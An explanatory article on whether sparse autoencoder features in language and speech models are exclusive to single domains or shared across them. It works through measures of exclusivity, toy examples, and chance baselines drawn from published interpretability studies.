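# Do the features in sparse dictionaries belong to single domains, or are they shared across them?

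## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would it mean for a feature to belong to one domain?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature. The dictionary is called sparse because only a small share of its entries are active on any one input. Researchers use SAEs to interpret networks. When features fire on recognisable things, such as Arabic script or a spoken vowel, the active ones give a rough account of what the network is representing.

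Some features might fire only on computer code and others only on French, or most might fire on many kinds of text. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, found that 6.2% of the features in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) fired in only one of four kinds of prompt, against 5.0% for a random baseline. To interpret that result, we need to know what a feature is and the several things that "belonging to a domain" can mean.

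### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, from layer to layer. In Mistral-7B, the model Luthra studied, this vector has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A good deal of evidence suggests that networks represent concepts as directions in such spaces. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the well-known result that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". On this view, an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, and most concepts have a weight of zero on most inputs. For example, the direction for DNA would have a weight of zero in a sentence about rain in Lyon.

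A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Superposition means using those extra directions to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only red is present, a measurement along the red arrow gives 1 and a measurement along either of the others gives −½. The ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, then recovers the colours exactly. When red and green are both present at full strength, the measurement along each is only ½, so the arrangement works well only if concepts rarely occur together.

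Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

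A neuron is a single unit of a layer, one coordinate axis of the layer's activation space. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a known example from a vision model, a neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in its own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition became the standard explanation for such neurons, because if concepts outnumber neurons, some neurons have to serve several concepts.

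Neurons can also look mixed for reasons other than overcrowding. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular concept directions make every neuron look mixed if they are rotated away from the neuron axes, even without overcrowding. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

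Work published in 2026 has challenged the low opinion of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write into the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Researchers still dispute how much these findings settle. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and that the label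 can depend on what counts as a single concept. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token.

The SAE that Luthra studied takes the residual stream as input, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A dictionary is still needed there because the residual stream has no neurons and its axes have no special status, so the meaningful directions have to be found. Crowding also seems most likely there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that neurons hold superposed concepts but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream.

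### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of feature activations, one number per feature:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the original vector, written x̂:

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts all four to make a loss small:

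loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with total feature activation and so pushes most activations to zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common alternative, the top-k method, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

A made-up dictionary with two dimensions and three features is small enough to check by hand. "Rain" has direction (1, 0), "French" has (0, 1) and "code" has (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder measures x along these same directions, b is zero, and c subtracts 0.1 from each measurement. The input is *il pleut* ("it is raining"), and the larger network's activation at the last token is x = (1.0, 0.8).

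The three measurements are 1.0 for rain, 0.8 for French and −1.24 for code. After the subtraction and the ReLU, the feature activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0. The decoder returns (0.9, 0.7), which misses x by 0.1 in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.02. With λ at 0.01, the penalty adds 0.016. Under top-k with k = 2 and no offsets, the SAE would keep 1.0 and 0.8 and reconstruct x exactly. With k = 1, it would keep only rain, and the activations would no longer show that the phrase is French. Whether a feature fires therefore depends partly on the sparsity setting.

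Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 6,144 features for the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, with a budget of 50 active features for each short frame of sound.

The loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction. It has no term for what a feature means or for how the larger network later uses the activation. The method also assumes that each concept is a single direction, that concepts combine by addition, and that few are active at once, as Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Where those assumptions fail, the SAE still returns features, but it may spread one concept over several of them. A wider dictionary also often replaces a general feature with narrower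 ones. Good evaluation scores offer little reassurance, since Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature is therefore an estimate of something in the network, and the number of features in a dictionary may not match the number of concepts the network represents.

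### Exclusive features and biased features

A domain is a class of inputs labelled by the analyst. Luthra's four domains were vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning, though all 200 inputs, including the "vision" prompts, were short texts without images. Aparin and colleagues sorted recordings into speech, music and environmental sounds.

Whether a feature belongs to one domain depends on how the domains are labelled, as the toy dictionary shows. Suppose the sample contains *il pleut*, "it is raining" and *le chat dort* ("the cat is sleeping"). The rain feature fires on the first two and the French feature on the first and third. If the domains are French and English, the French feature belongs to one domain and the rain feature is shared. If the same sentences are relabelled as "weather" and "animals", with no change to the network or the SAE, the rain feature belongs to one domain and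 the French feature is shared.

A domain-exclusive feature fires on inputs from one domain and never on the others in the sample. In Luthra's sample, a feature that fired on only three of the 50 vision prompts would qualify if it fired on none of the 150 prompts from other domains. It could stop qualifying if the sample grew, since it might fire on a new prompt from another domain.

A domain-biased feature fires more often in one domain than elsewhere but is not confined to it. The best-documented example is a feature for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues examined. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the feature was about 3,300 times more likely to fire on a token of Arabic script than on other tokens. It is not exclusive to Arabic script, because about one in five of the tokens it fires on is something else, though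 most people would still call it an Arabic feature.

Only 25% of the Arabic feature's weakest firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5, so an analyst who ignores weak firings will see a much purer feature than one who counts everything above zero. Studies that report "specialised" features often mean features that are biased towards one domain. Aparin and colleagues, for instance, count a feature as specialised when it is active significantly more often in one domain than in the rest. The Arabic feature would easily meet that criterion.

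### Three claims about division by function

When people say that a network's representations are "partitioned by function", they may be claiming any of three things:

1. Single features are confined to domains.
2. Groups of features, or larger parts of the network, divide by domain.
3. Removing one part damages only one ability.

An exclusive share such as 6.2% bears directly on the first claim alone. The other two can hold when it is false.

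A group of features can identify a domain even if none of them is exclusive to it. Suppose 100 features each fire on 8% of code tokens and 2% of English tokens, and another 100 have the rates reversed. A typical code token then activates about eight features from the first group and two from the second, and over a whole passage the balance almost always identifies the domain. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. They recorded which features fired within the same blocks of 256 tokens and grouped those that tended to fire together. When they split the features into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. This match with document type is informative, but the existence of two groups means little, because a clustering algorithm returns as many groups as requested.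 Features in the same group also pointed in similar directions, far more than in randomised controls, although the grouping had not used direction. The analysis distinguishes groups by the proportion of their features that fire, so an individual feature can also fire outside its group's domain.

The third claim concerns damage, and researchers test it by ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen parts and measuring what is lost. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, predictions of Arabic characters got worse. In the examples they show, the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The feature also fires outside Arabic script, but mostly weakly, and weak firings have little effect on the output. A feature can therefore fire in several domains while affecting predictions almost entirely in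 one.

Larger removals can also be selective. Aparin and colleagues ranked features by how well they distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels, then deleted them in that order. Deleting 1,152 features, about 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely eliminated recognition of "A", while recognition of the other vowels held steady until more than 27% were deleted. The ranking did not require deleted features to be inactive on the other vowels. The gap between 19% and 27% is also narrow, so the selectivity is modest.

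Features can also be exclusive to one domain even if the network's abilities are not separated by domain. A feature may fire only on French but have no influence on what the network writes in French, because the SAE learned it from the activations and not from their effects.

### Switching features off, and using them as alarms

These distinctions matter to anyone who wants to remove a capability by suppressing the features behind it, because other abilities that use the same features may suffer. Aparin and colleagues tried to stop Whisper from detecting speech in recordings that contained none. They took 100 features linked to the error and pushed them in the opposite direction. A moderate push cut the false detections from 37% to 11% of recordings and raised the word error rate on real speech only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A push three times as strong nearly eliminated the false detections but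 drove the word error rate to 98.4%. Shared features may explain the damage, but a push that strong may also have moved the activations outside the range the model can process. Removal can also fall short if it targets too few features. In the same study, erasing the information about a speaker's accent took about 2,000 of the 6,144 features.

The opposite risk, for a monitor, is that an alarm built on one domain's feature will go off in another. If someone had used the Arabic feature to detect Arabic script and counted every firing, 19% of the alarms would have been false. Requiring an activation above 5 would cut that to 2%, but the detector would then miss every passage where the feature fires weakly. These rates also depend on how common Arabic script is in the text. If it were ten times rarer and the firing rates stayed the same, about seven in ten alarms would be false when counting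 every firing.

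## How do researchers measure whether a feature is exclusive to a domain?

Measures of exclusivity, like the false-alarm rates for the Arabic feature, start from how much a feature fires in each domain. They combine these numbers differently, so a feature can count as exclusive under one measure but not under another.

A hypothetical sample has 4,000 documents, 1,000 from each of four domains: code, French, medicine and law. Feature A fires in 100 code documents and nowhere else. Feature B fires in 100 code documents and one French document. Feature C fires in 400 code documents and in 200 from each of the other domains. Feature D fires in only two documents, both code.

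For any feature, let n_d be the number of documents in domain d in which it fires. Its firing rate r_d is n_d divided by the total number of documents in the domain, and m_d is its mean activation across all those documents, including the ones where it doesn't fire. For simplicity, every firing in the example has an activation of 1, so m_d equals r_d.

### Strict exclusivity and firing-rate margins

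Strict exclusivity is the test for a domain-exclusive feature. In symbols, a feature passes for domain d if:

n_d > 0, and n_e = 0 for every other domain e

The exclusive share is the number of features that pass, divided by the number considered. Luthra's 6.2% is one such share. In the example, A and D pass. B fails because of a single document, although 99% of its firings are in code. D passes based on only two documents, and two firings scattered at random over the sample would fall in the same domain about a quarter of the time.

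A firing-rate margin tolerates the occasional stray firing. Aparin and colleagues assigned a feature to domain d if its rate there exceeded its rate in every other domain by at least a threshold τ:

r_d − r_e ≥ τ for every other domain e

The researchers used thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 for frames and 0.5 and 0.3 for whole recordings. They labeled features that met no threshold "unassigned" and those that never fired "dead". They also repeated the test on pairs of domains, which is easier to pass because the top rate has to exceed only one other rate.

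With τ at 0.04, A, B and C pass and D fails. At 0.1, B also fails, by 0.001. At 0.2, only C passes, although it is the least concentrated of the four, and at 0.3 none pass. A feature whose firing rate never reaches τ cannot pass, however concentrated it is, so the rule favours features that fire often.

### Measures based on activation strength

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared mean activations. With K languages, a feature's score for language d is its mean activation there minus the average of its means in the others:

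ν_d = m_d − (sum of m_e over the other languages) / (K − 1)

They ranked features by ν for each language and treated the top few as specific to that language. In the example, C ranks first for code with 0.2, followed by A with 0.1, B with 0.0997 and D with 0.002. Because ν also depends on activation strength, D would rank first with 0.3 if its activation were 150 in each of its two documents.

A ranking without a cut-off always has a top feature, even if no feature is exclusive. The averaging also lets a feature score highly for two languages at once. Deng and colleagues used ten languages, so a feature with a mean activation of 1 in French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight would score 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, for both. In six layers of one model, they found that the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish.

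A share of activation removes the effect of overall size. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied models that place images and text in one space. They call a feature's mean activation its energy, and define its modality score as the part of that energy that comes from images:

modality score = m_image / (m_image + m_text)

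A score near 1 means that almost all the energy comes from images, a score near 0 means that almost all of it comes from text, and a score of ½ means that the two contribute equally. In the four-domain example, the same share for code is 100% for A and D, 99% for B and 40% for C. An even spread across the four domains would give 25%.

A feature can have equal energy in two domains but fire much more often in one of them. If it fires on 1% of images with an activation of 50 and on half of captions with an activation of 1, its mean activation is 0.5 in both domains, and the score is also 0.5.

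Some researchers turn a continuous ratio into a yes-or-no test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained to reconstruct two activation vectors at once, such as those from two layers of a model. A feature counts as exclusive to one input if a ratio comparing the two inputs is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A 90% cut-off on activation share would count feature B as exclusive, but the strict test would not.

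### Entropy over domains

Entropy measures how evenly a feature's activity spreads over all the domains. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted for SAE features an entropy measure that other researchers had designed for neurons, and named the result SAE-LAPE. They first find the share of tokens on which a feature fires in each language. They divide these rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and then take the entropy:

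q_d = r_d / (sum of all r_e)

H = −(sum of q_d log q_d over all domains)

An entropy of zero means that all of a feature's activity is in one domain. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum for four domains is 2 bits, which a feature reaches by firing equally often in each. A and D score 0. B has normalised rates of 100/101 and 1/101, so its entropy is about 0.08 bits. C has rates of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so its entropy is about 1.92 bits. Andrylie and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 1.39, and B and C would score about 0.06 and 1.33.

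Luthra also reports an entropy of 3.23. The entropy of one feature's spread over the four domains can be at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so the 3.23 must measure something else.

Since A and D have the same entropy, the measure needs a safeguard against rare features. Andrylie and colleagues keep only features that, in at least one language, fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. They then assign each feature to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate, and call it language-specific if only one language qualifies. None of the four example features would pass the first filter, because even C fires in only 40% of code documents.

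The half-of-maximum rule can class a feature as specific to one language even if it fires often on others. Among the study's 15 languages, a feature that fired on every French token and on 49% of the tokens in each other language would count as French. Its entropy across languages would be 2.68 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71. The method also ignores how strongly a feature activates. One feature classed as specific to Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

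The example features come out as follows, with the margin, score and share all calculated for code:

| Feature | Strictly exclusive | Smallest margin over another domain | Mean difference ν | Share of activation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.100 | 0.100 | 100% | 0 |
| B | no | 0.099 | 0.0997 | 99% | 0.08 |
| C | no | 0.200 | 0.200 | 40% | 1.92 |
| D | yes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 100% | 0 |

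C ranks first by margin and mean difference, which measure the size of a gap, but last by share and entropy, which measure concentration. No column separates A, which fired 100 times, from both C and D, so a sensible test needs a measure of concentration and a minimum number of firings.

The choice of measure may matter less for picking out the most extreme features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares three rankings of features by how well they pick out reasoning text. The first uses the difference in mean activation divided by its spread, the second uses the probability that a reasoning text activates the feature more than a non-reasoning text does, and the third uses a ratio of firing frequencies. The three top-100 lists overlapped substantially in the model layer tested. The choice matters more for a percentage calculated over a whole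 dictionary, because that percentage also depends on features like B and D, which may not appear in a top-100 list.

### Overlap between the sets active in two domains

Jaccard overlap describes a pair of domains instead of a single feature. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of features active in each, then:

J = (number of features in both sets) / (number in at least one)

In the example, all four features are active in code, B and C in French, and only C in medicine and in law. The overlap of code with French is 2/4, or 0.5, and the overlap of medicine with law is 1. B is active in one French document and C in 200, but the overlap counts them equally.

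With only two domains, 1 − J is exactly the share of live features (those that fire at least once in the sample) that are strictly exclusive. This equality no longer holds with more domains. For example, code and medicine have an overlap of 0.25 because A, B and D fire in code but not in medicine, but B also fires in French, so it is not exclusive to code.

The result depends heavily on which features are included in each set. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) included a feature in a task's set if it fired at least once in any of that task's messages. Across nine tasks, the average overlap between pairs of sets was 0.906. But only 50 of the dictionary's 4,096 features ever fired, and Wu and Zhu warn that pooling many messages may have put the same few features in nearly every task's set.

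*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) compares only the top 2% of features for each domain and finds that the overlap between languages, counting code as a language, never exceeds 0.0029. Two random 2% samples from the same pool would overlap by about 0.01, so the ranking seems to favor features that distinguish the languages. The two studies differ in other ways, but the definition of the sets could account for much of the gap between their results, since two domains could activate the same 1,000 features and share none of their top 20.

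A fixed cut-off also gives every domain a set of the same size. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) takes the 10% of neurons with the highest mean activation in each layer, which hides any difference in how many neurons two domains use. Researchers are free to choose where the cut-off falls. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tries several set sizes and uses the top 10 features for most of its analysis.

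The choice of which features to count can even change the trend in overlap. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measures how much the features for different summary-judging criteria overlap in successive blocks of a dictionary for Qwen 3.5. Overlap tended to rise from the first block to the last when all active features were counted (rank correlation 0.60), but showed no clear trend when only features selective for a criterion were counted (−0.10).

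A Jaccard value is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found an average overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, compared with 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. Some studies, including Luthra's, also report overlap between texts from the same domain. High values there show that the domain activates a consistent set of features, but not that those features are exclusive to it, since the same features might also fire on texts from other domains.

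### Choices that change the answer

The share of features that are exclusive depends on whether researchers divide by all the features in the dictionary, the live ones, or some top-ranked group. Luthra divided by the "top features". If five of Wu and Zhu's 50 live features were exclusive to one task, they would make up 10% of the live features but 0.12% of the dictionary. Weighting features by energy can change the share as much. In one dictionary that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained, 512 of 4,096 features held about 99% of the energy. If only those 512 were exclusive, the exclusive share would be 12.5% by count and about 99% by energy.

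Even after researchers exclude dead features, rare ones can look distinctive simply because they seldom fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect when comparing dictionaries. Features without a close match in a reference dictionary had median firing rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for features with a match. A baseline matched for firing rate accounted for a substantial part of the unmatched features' apparent novelty.

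The same feature can seem more or less exclusive to a domain depending on whether researchers count tokens, documents or books. Suppose that a feature fires at random on one French token in 1,000 and one English token in 100,000. In documents of 1,000 tokens, it fires at least once in 63% of the French ones and 1% of the English ones. In books of 100,000 tokens, it fires in practically every French book and 63% of the English ones. The difference between the French and English rates is therefore 0.001 for tokens, 0.62 for documents and 0.37 for books.

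Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, define a text's active set as every feature that fires on any of its tokens, so longer texts usually have larger sets. A strict test of exclusivity gives the same result whether firings are counted by token or by text, as long as every token is included, because a single firing outside the domain disqualifies a feature. The result can change if the analyst looks at only some of the tokens. Luthra recorded only the last token of each prompt, so a feature could fire earlier in a prompt from another domain and still count as exclusive. Karne also used the last token, after finding that averaging over the text preserved the order of the results but separated them less cleanly from the baselines.

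Whether a feature counts as exclusive also depends on the firing threshold. If B's one French firing is weak, a slightly higher threshold makes B exclusive. The same change might remove D altogether, which would change the denominator. The type of SAE also sets its own threshold. Karne's SAEs, for example, have a learned cut-off for each feature. To test how stable their features were, Aparin and colleagues kept the 50 × n largest activations in a recording of n frames, so whether a weak activation counted depended on the rest of the recording.

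Thresholds on firing rates do not transfer easily from neurons to SAE features. The original neuron method discarded rates below the 95th percentile, which was 0.505 for neurons in one large model. Andrylie and colleagues found that the same percentile was 0.0007 for their SAE features, so low that it would exclude almost nothing.

A feature appears more exclusive to one domain when the samples from other domains are smaller. For example, if feature B fires in an average of one in 1,000 French documents, a sample of 1,000 French documents has a 37% chance of containing none in which B fires. With a sample of 100, the chance rises to 90%.

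Raw counts can also make a feature look more exclusive than it is when one domain has more documents in the sample. Suppose a feature fires in 10% of documents in each of four domains, but the sample has 10,000 code documents and 1,000 from each of the other three. Then 77% of the documents it fires in are code, and entropy calculated from those counts would be about 1.15 bits instead of 2. SAE-LAPE avoids this by using rates, and Deng and colleagues avoid it by giving each language equal weight. Neither step corrects for a lack of variety within a domain. Aparin and colleagues drew speech and environmental sounds from six datasets each but music from only one, so they had less chance of seeing a feature fire on an unusual kind of music.

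Changing the domain labels can make a shared feature exclusive, as it did with the rain feature. Merging domains can increase the number of strictly exclusive features but never reduce it. If an analyst combines medicine and law, for example, a feature that fires only in those two domains becomes exclusive. Splitting domains can only reduce the number.

The four labels in the example also overlap, since a French leaflet about a medicine fits two of them. B's one French document might be a programming tutorial, in which case B may be a pure code feature that failed the test because the document was labelled French rather than code. Audio has similar borderline cases. Aparin and colleagues list the DEMAND dataset as environmental noise in their training data but group it with speech in their test for specialisation.

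### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

Of the four example features, 50% are exclusive under the strict test and 75% with a 90% cut-off on activation share. With a firing-rate margin, the share is 25% at a margin of 0.2 and zero at 0.3. If the dictionary also had 96 dead features, counting them would lower the share under the strict test from 50% to 2%.

Published figures differ in several of these ways at once. Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million, or roughly 0.03%. The gap between this and Luthra's 6.2% doesn't establish that features divide far less by language than by Luthra's four kinds of prompt, because the methods differed. Andrylie and colleagues required a feature to fire in at least 98% of a language's examples and divided by every feature in 16 layers, while a feature could pass Luthra's test by firing on a single prompt.

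The same procedure identified 503 features shared by two or more languages. Of the 1,043 features it assigned to at least one language, 52% were therefore language-specific, which reverses the order of the two studies. Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things.

Researchers could make their results easier to compare by publishing each feature's firing count and mean activation in every domain, along with the domain sizes. Readers could then recalculate any of the single-feature measures, although they would still have to accept the original choice of unit, firing threshold and labels.

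## How many exclusive features would chance alone produce?

In the four-domain example, feature D passed the strict test with only two firings, which could easily have landed in the same domain by chance. Real dictionaries can contain thousands of features that fire this rarely, so the share of exclusive features means little without an estimate of what it would be if features fired without regard to domain.

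### The chance rate

Suppose a feature fires on n inputs scattered at random over D domains of equal size. The first firing can land anywhere. Each of the remaining n − 1 has a one-in-D chance of landing in the same domain, so the feature looks exclusive with a probability of about:

(1/D)^(n − 1) = D^(1 − n)

The exact figure is a little lower, because a feature counts only once per prompt, so each firing leaves one fewer prompt in its domain for the next. Luthra's sample had four domains of 50 prompts each. After one firing, 49 of the remaining 199 prompts are in the same domain, so two firings share a domain with probability 49/199. Three firings share a domain with probability (49/199) × (48/198), and so on.

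| Firings (n) | Approximate chance, 4^(1 − n) | Exact chance, 4 domains of 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 0.0002% |

The baseline for a whole dictionary is the average of these probabilities over its live features, and features that rarely fire account for most of it. Suppose 100 features fire once, 100 fire twice, 100 fire three times and 700 fire at least ten times. Chance alone would make about 131 of the 1,000 features (13%) look exclusive, and 100 of those would be the features that fired once. Counting only features that fire at least three times would lower the share to 0.75%. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sets a minimum of eight firings for an audit of its dictionaries. In Luthra's design, that minimum would cut each feature's chance of looking exclusive by accident to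 0.004%.

The baseline also depends on the number and relative sizes of the domains. With two equal domains instead of four, five random firings share a domain 6% of the time. With 10,000 code documents and 1,000 from each of three other domains, they share one 27% of the time, nearly always code.

### Zeros that come from small samples

As with feature B, a sample can miss the few outside inputs that activate a feature, which statisticians call a sampling zero. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of code prompts and 1% of all other prompts. The probability that it fires on none of the 150 outside prompts is 0.99^150, or about 22%. More than one in five such features would therefore appear exclusive to code, although they only fire more often on it.

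The chance formula does not account for this error. The feature would fire on about 15 code prompts, and the probability of 15 random firings all landing in one domain is below one in a hundred million. We would correctly conclude that the feature is related to code, but the label "exclusive" would still be wrong. So an exclusive share well above the chance rate is evidence of domain bias, but only weak evidence of strict exclusivity.

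A feature that never fires on 150 prompts from outside a domain could still have a true firing rate there of up to about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, an analyst would need about 3,000 such prompts with no firings. Small samples can also miss features that are truly exclusive. A feature that fires on 1% of code prompts and nowhere else has a 61% chance of not firing on any of 50 code prompts, in which case the analyst would count it as dead.

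Larger samples usually lower the share of a dictionary's features that look exclusive. Suppose that half the features fire on 1% of prompts and half on 0.1%, all without regard to domain. With 50 prompts in each of four domains, 49% of live features would look exclusive. With 500 per domain, 19% would, and with 5,000, almost none would. In a real dictionary the share can fall more slowly, because a larger sample also includes features that had not fired before. These have only one or two firings, so they often look exclusive by chance.

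Statistically significant results from a small sample may not hold up in a larger one. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied how switching off single SAE features changes a language model's predictions. Every explanation that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant and had replicated across subsets of the data.

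### What each baseline removes

A random baseline keeps some of the structure in the data and destroys the rest. Any excess of exclusive features over the baseline can come only from the destroyed structure, so different baselines support different conclusions.

The simplest way to estimate the chance rate is to shuffle the domain labels at random while leaving every firing in place. This breaks the link between features and domains but preserves the domain sizes and each feature's number of firings. It also preserves the tendency of some features to fire together, if the same shuffled labels are used for every feature. Averaging the results of the strict test over many shuffles gives the chance rates in the table.

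Dividing the inputs into random groups of the original sizes gives a valid chance baseline if the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. A document about rain, for example, will activate the rain feature repeatedly. Suppose a feature fires on ten tokens, all in one French document. If we shuffled the labels of individual tokens, the feature would look exclusive about 0.0004% of the time. If we assigned whole documents to random groups, it would look exclusive every time. The second baseline is the right one because the feature has been seen in only one document. Prompts written from a common template are not independent either, so they need the same treatment.

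A baseline that removes too much of the data's structure makes ordinary results look impressive. Noël compared dictionaries trained from the same starting point and found that matching features fired hardest on the same token 13.9% of the time. The baseline drew tokens at random from those on which the feature fired at all, and gave 3.5%, so the agreement was about four times chance. If the baseline had drawn from all of the roughly 197,000 tokens in the corpus, the same agreement would have looked tens of thousands of times better than chance.

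The usual baseline for overlap between two domains is the overlap between two random sets of features, each the same size as the real set it replaces.

Another baseline replaces the learned dictionary with random directions but keeps the network unchanged, so its activations can still differ by domain. If French text occupies one region of activation space, some random directions will point towards that region and fire mostly on French. If the learned dictionary's share of exclusive features were above the shuffled-label rate but no higher than the random-direction rate, that would mean the activations separate by domain and learning the dictionary added nothing to the separation.

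A baseline built from random directions must be matched carefully to the trained dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 features. The two had nearly the same average number of active features, but the random encoder's median was 50, less than half its average, and 11% of its features never fired in the calibration sample. Rare features account for most of the exclusivity expected by chance, so two dictionaries with the same average activity can have very different baselines. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a control with random decoder directions had more active features than the trained SAEs in every setting but reconstructed the activations less well.

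The most drastic baseline randomises the weights of the studied network and then trains an SAE on it. This removes everything the network learned but keeps its architecture and the structure of the input text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They redrew the weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the originals, in some cases keeping the learned vectors for each token. They then had a language model describe features and tested how well each description identified the tokens that activate the feature. Scores for the trained and randomised networks were often similar, especially in larger models. When the researchers instead fed a trained network fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell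 nearly to chance.

The features of the random networks tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but this did not happen in the random ones. Because domains differ in vocabulary, a feature that fires only on the word *pluie* could be exclusive to French even in a network with random weights. A share of exclusive features above the shuffled-label baseline may therefore reflect the words in the sample, and comparing it with a random-weights baseline would show this.

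Stability may separate the two cases better than descriptions do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also score well on automatic descriptions, but do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start.

### Overlap in a pool of 50 features

Comparing against random feature sets of the same size matters most when few features are live. Wu and Zhu's average overlap of 0.906 between tasks came from a dictionary in which only 50 of 4,096 features were live. They trained it on messages that two vision-language models exchanged as lists of numbers instead of text. For each question in nine benchmarks, the models acted as planner, critic and refiner, producing one message in each role.

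If two tasks each activate s features chosen at random from L live ones, they share s²/L on average, which gives an overlap of about:

s / (2L − s)

With 50 live features, two random sets of 48 would have an overlap of 0.92. If all 4,096 features were live, the overlap would be 0.006. So when each task's set contains nearly every live feature, high overlap is not evidence that the tasks share anything in particular.

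How much of the observed overlap of 0.906 is due to chance depends on the set sizes. If the nine sets are of similar size, each must contain at least about 36 features, because smaller sets with so much in common could not cover all 50. Random sets of 36 would overlap by 0.56, well below the observed value, while random sets of 47 or 48 would overlap by 0.89 to 0.92, which would account for all of it.

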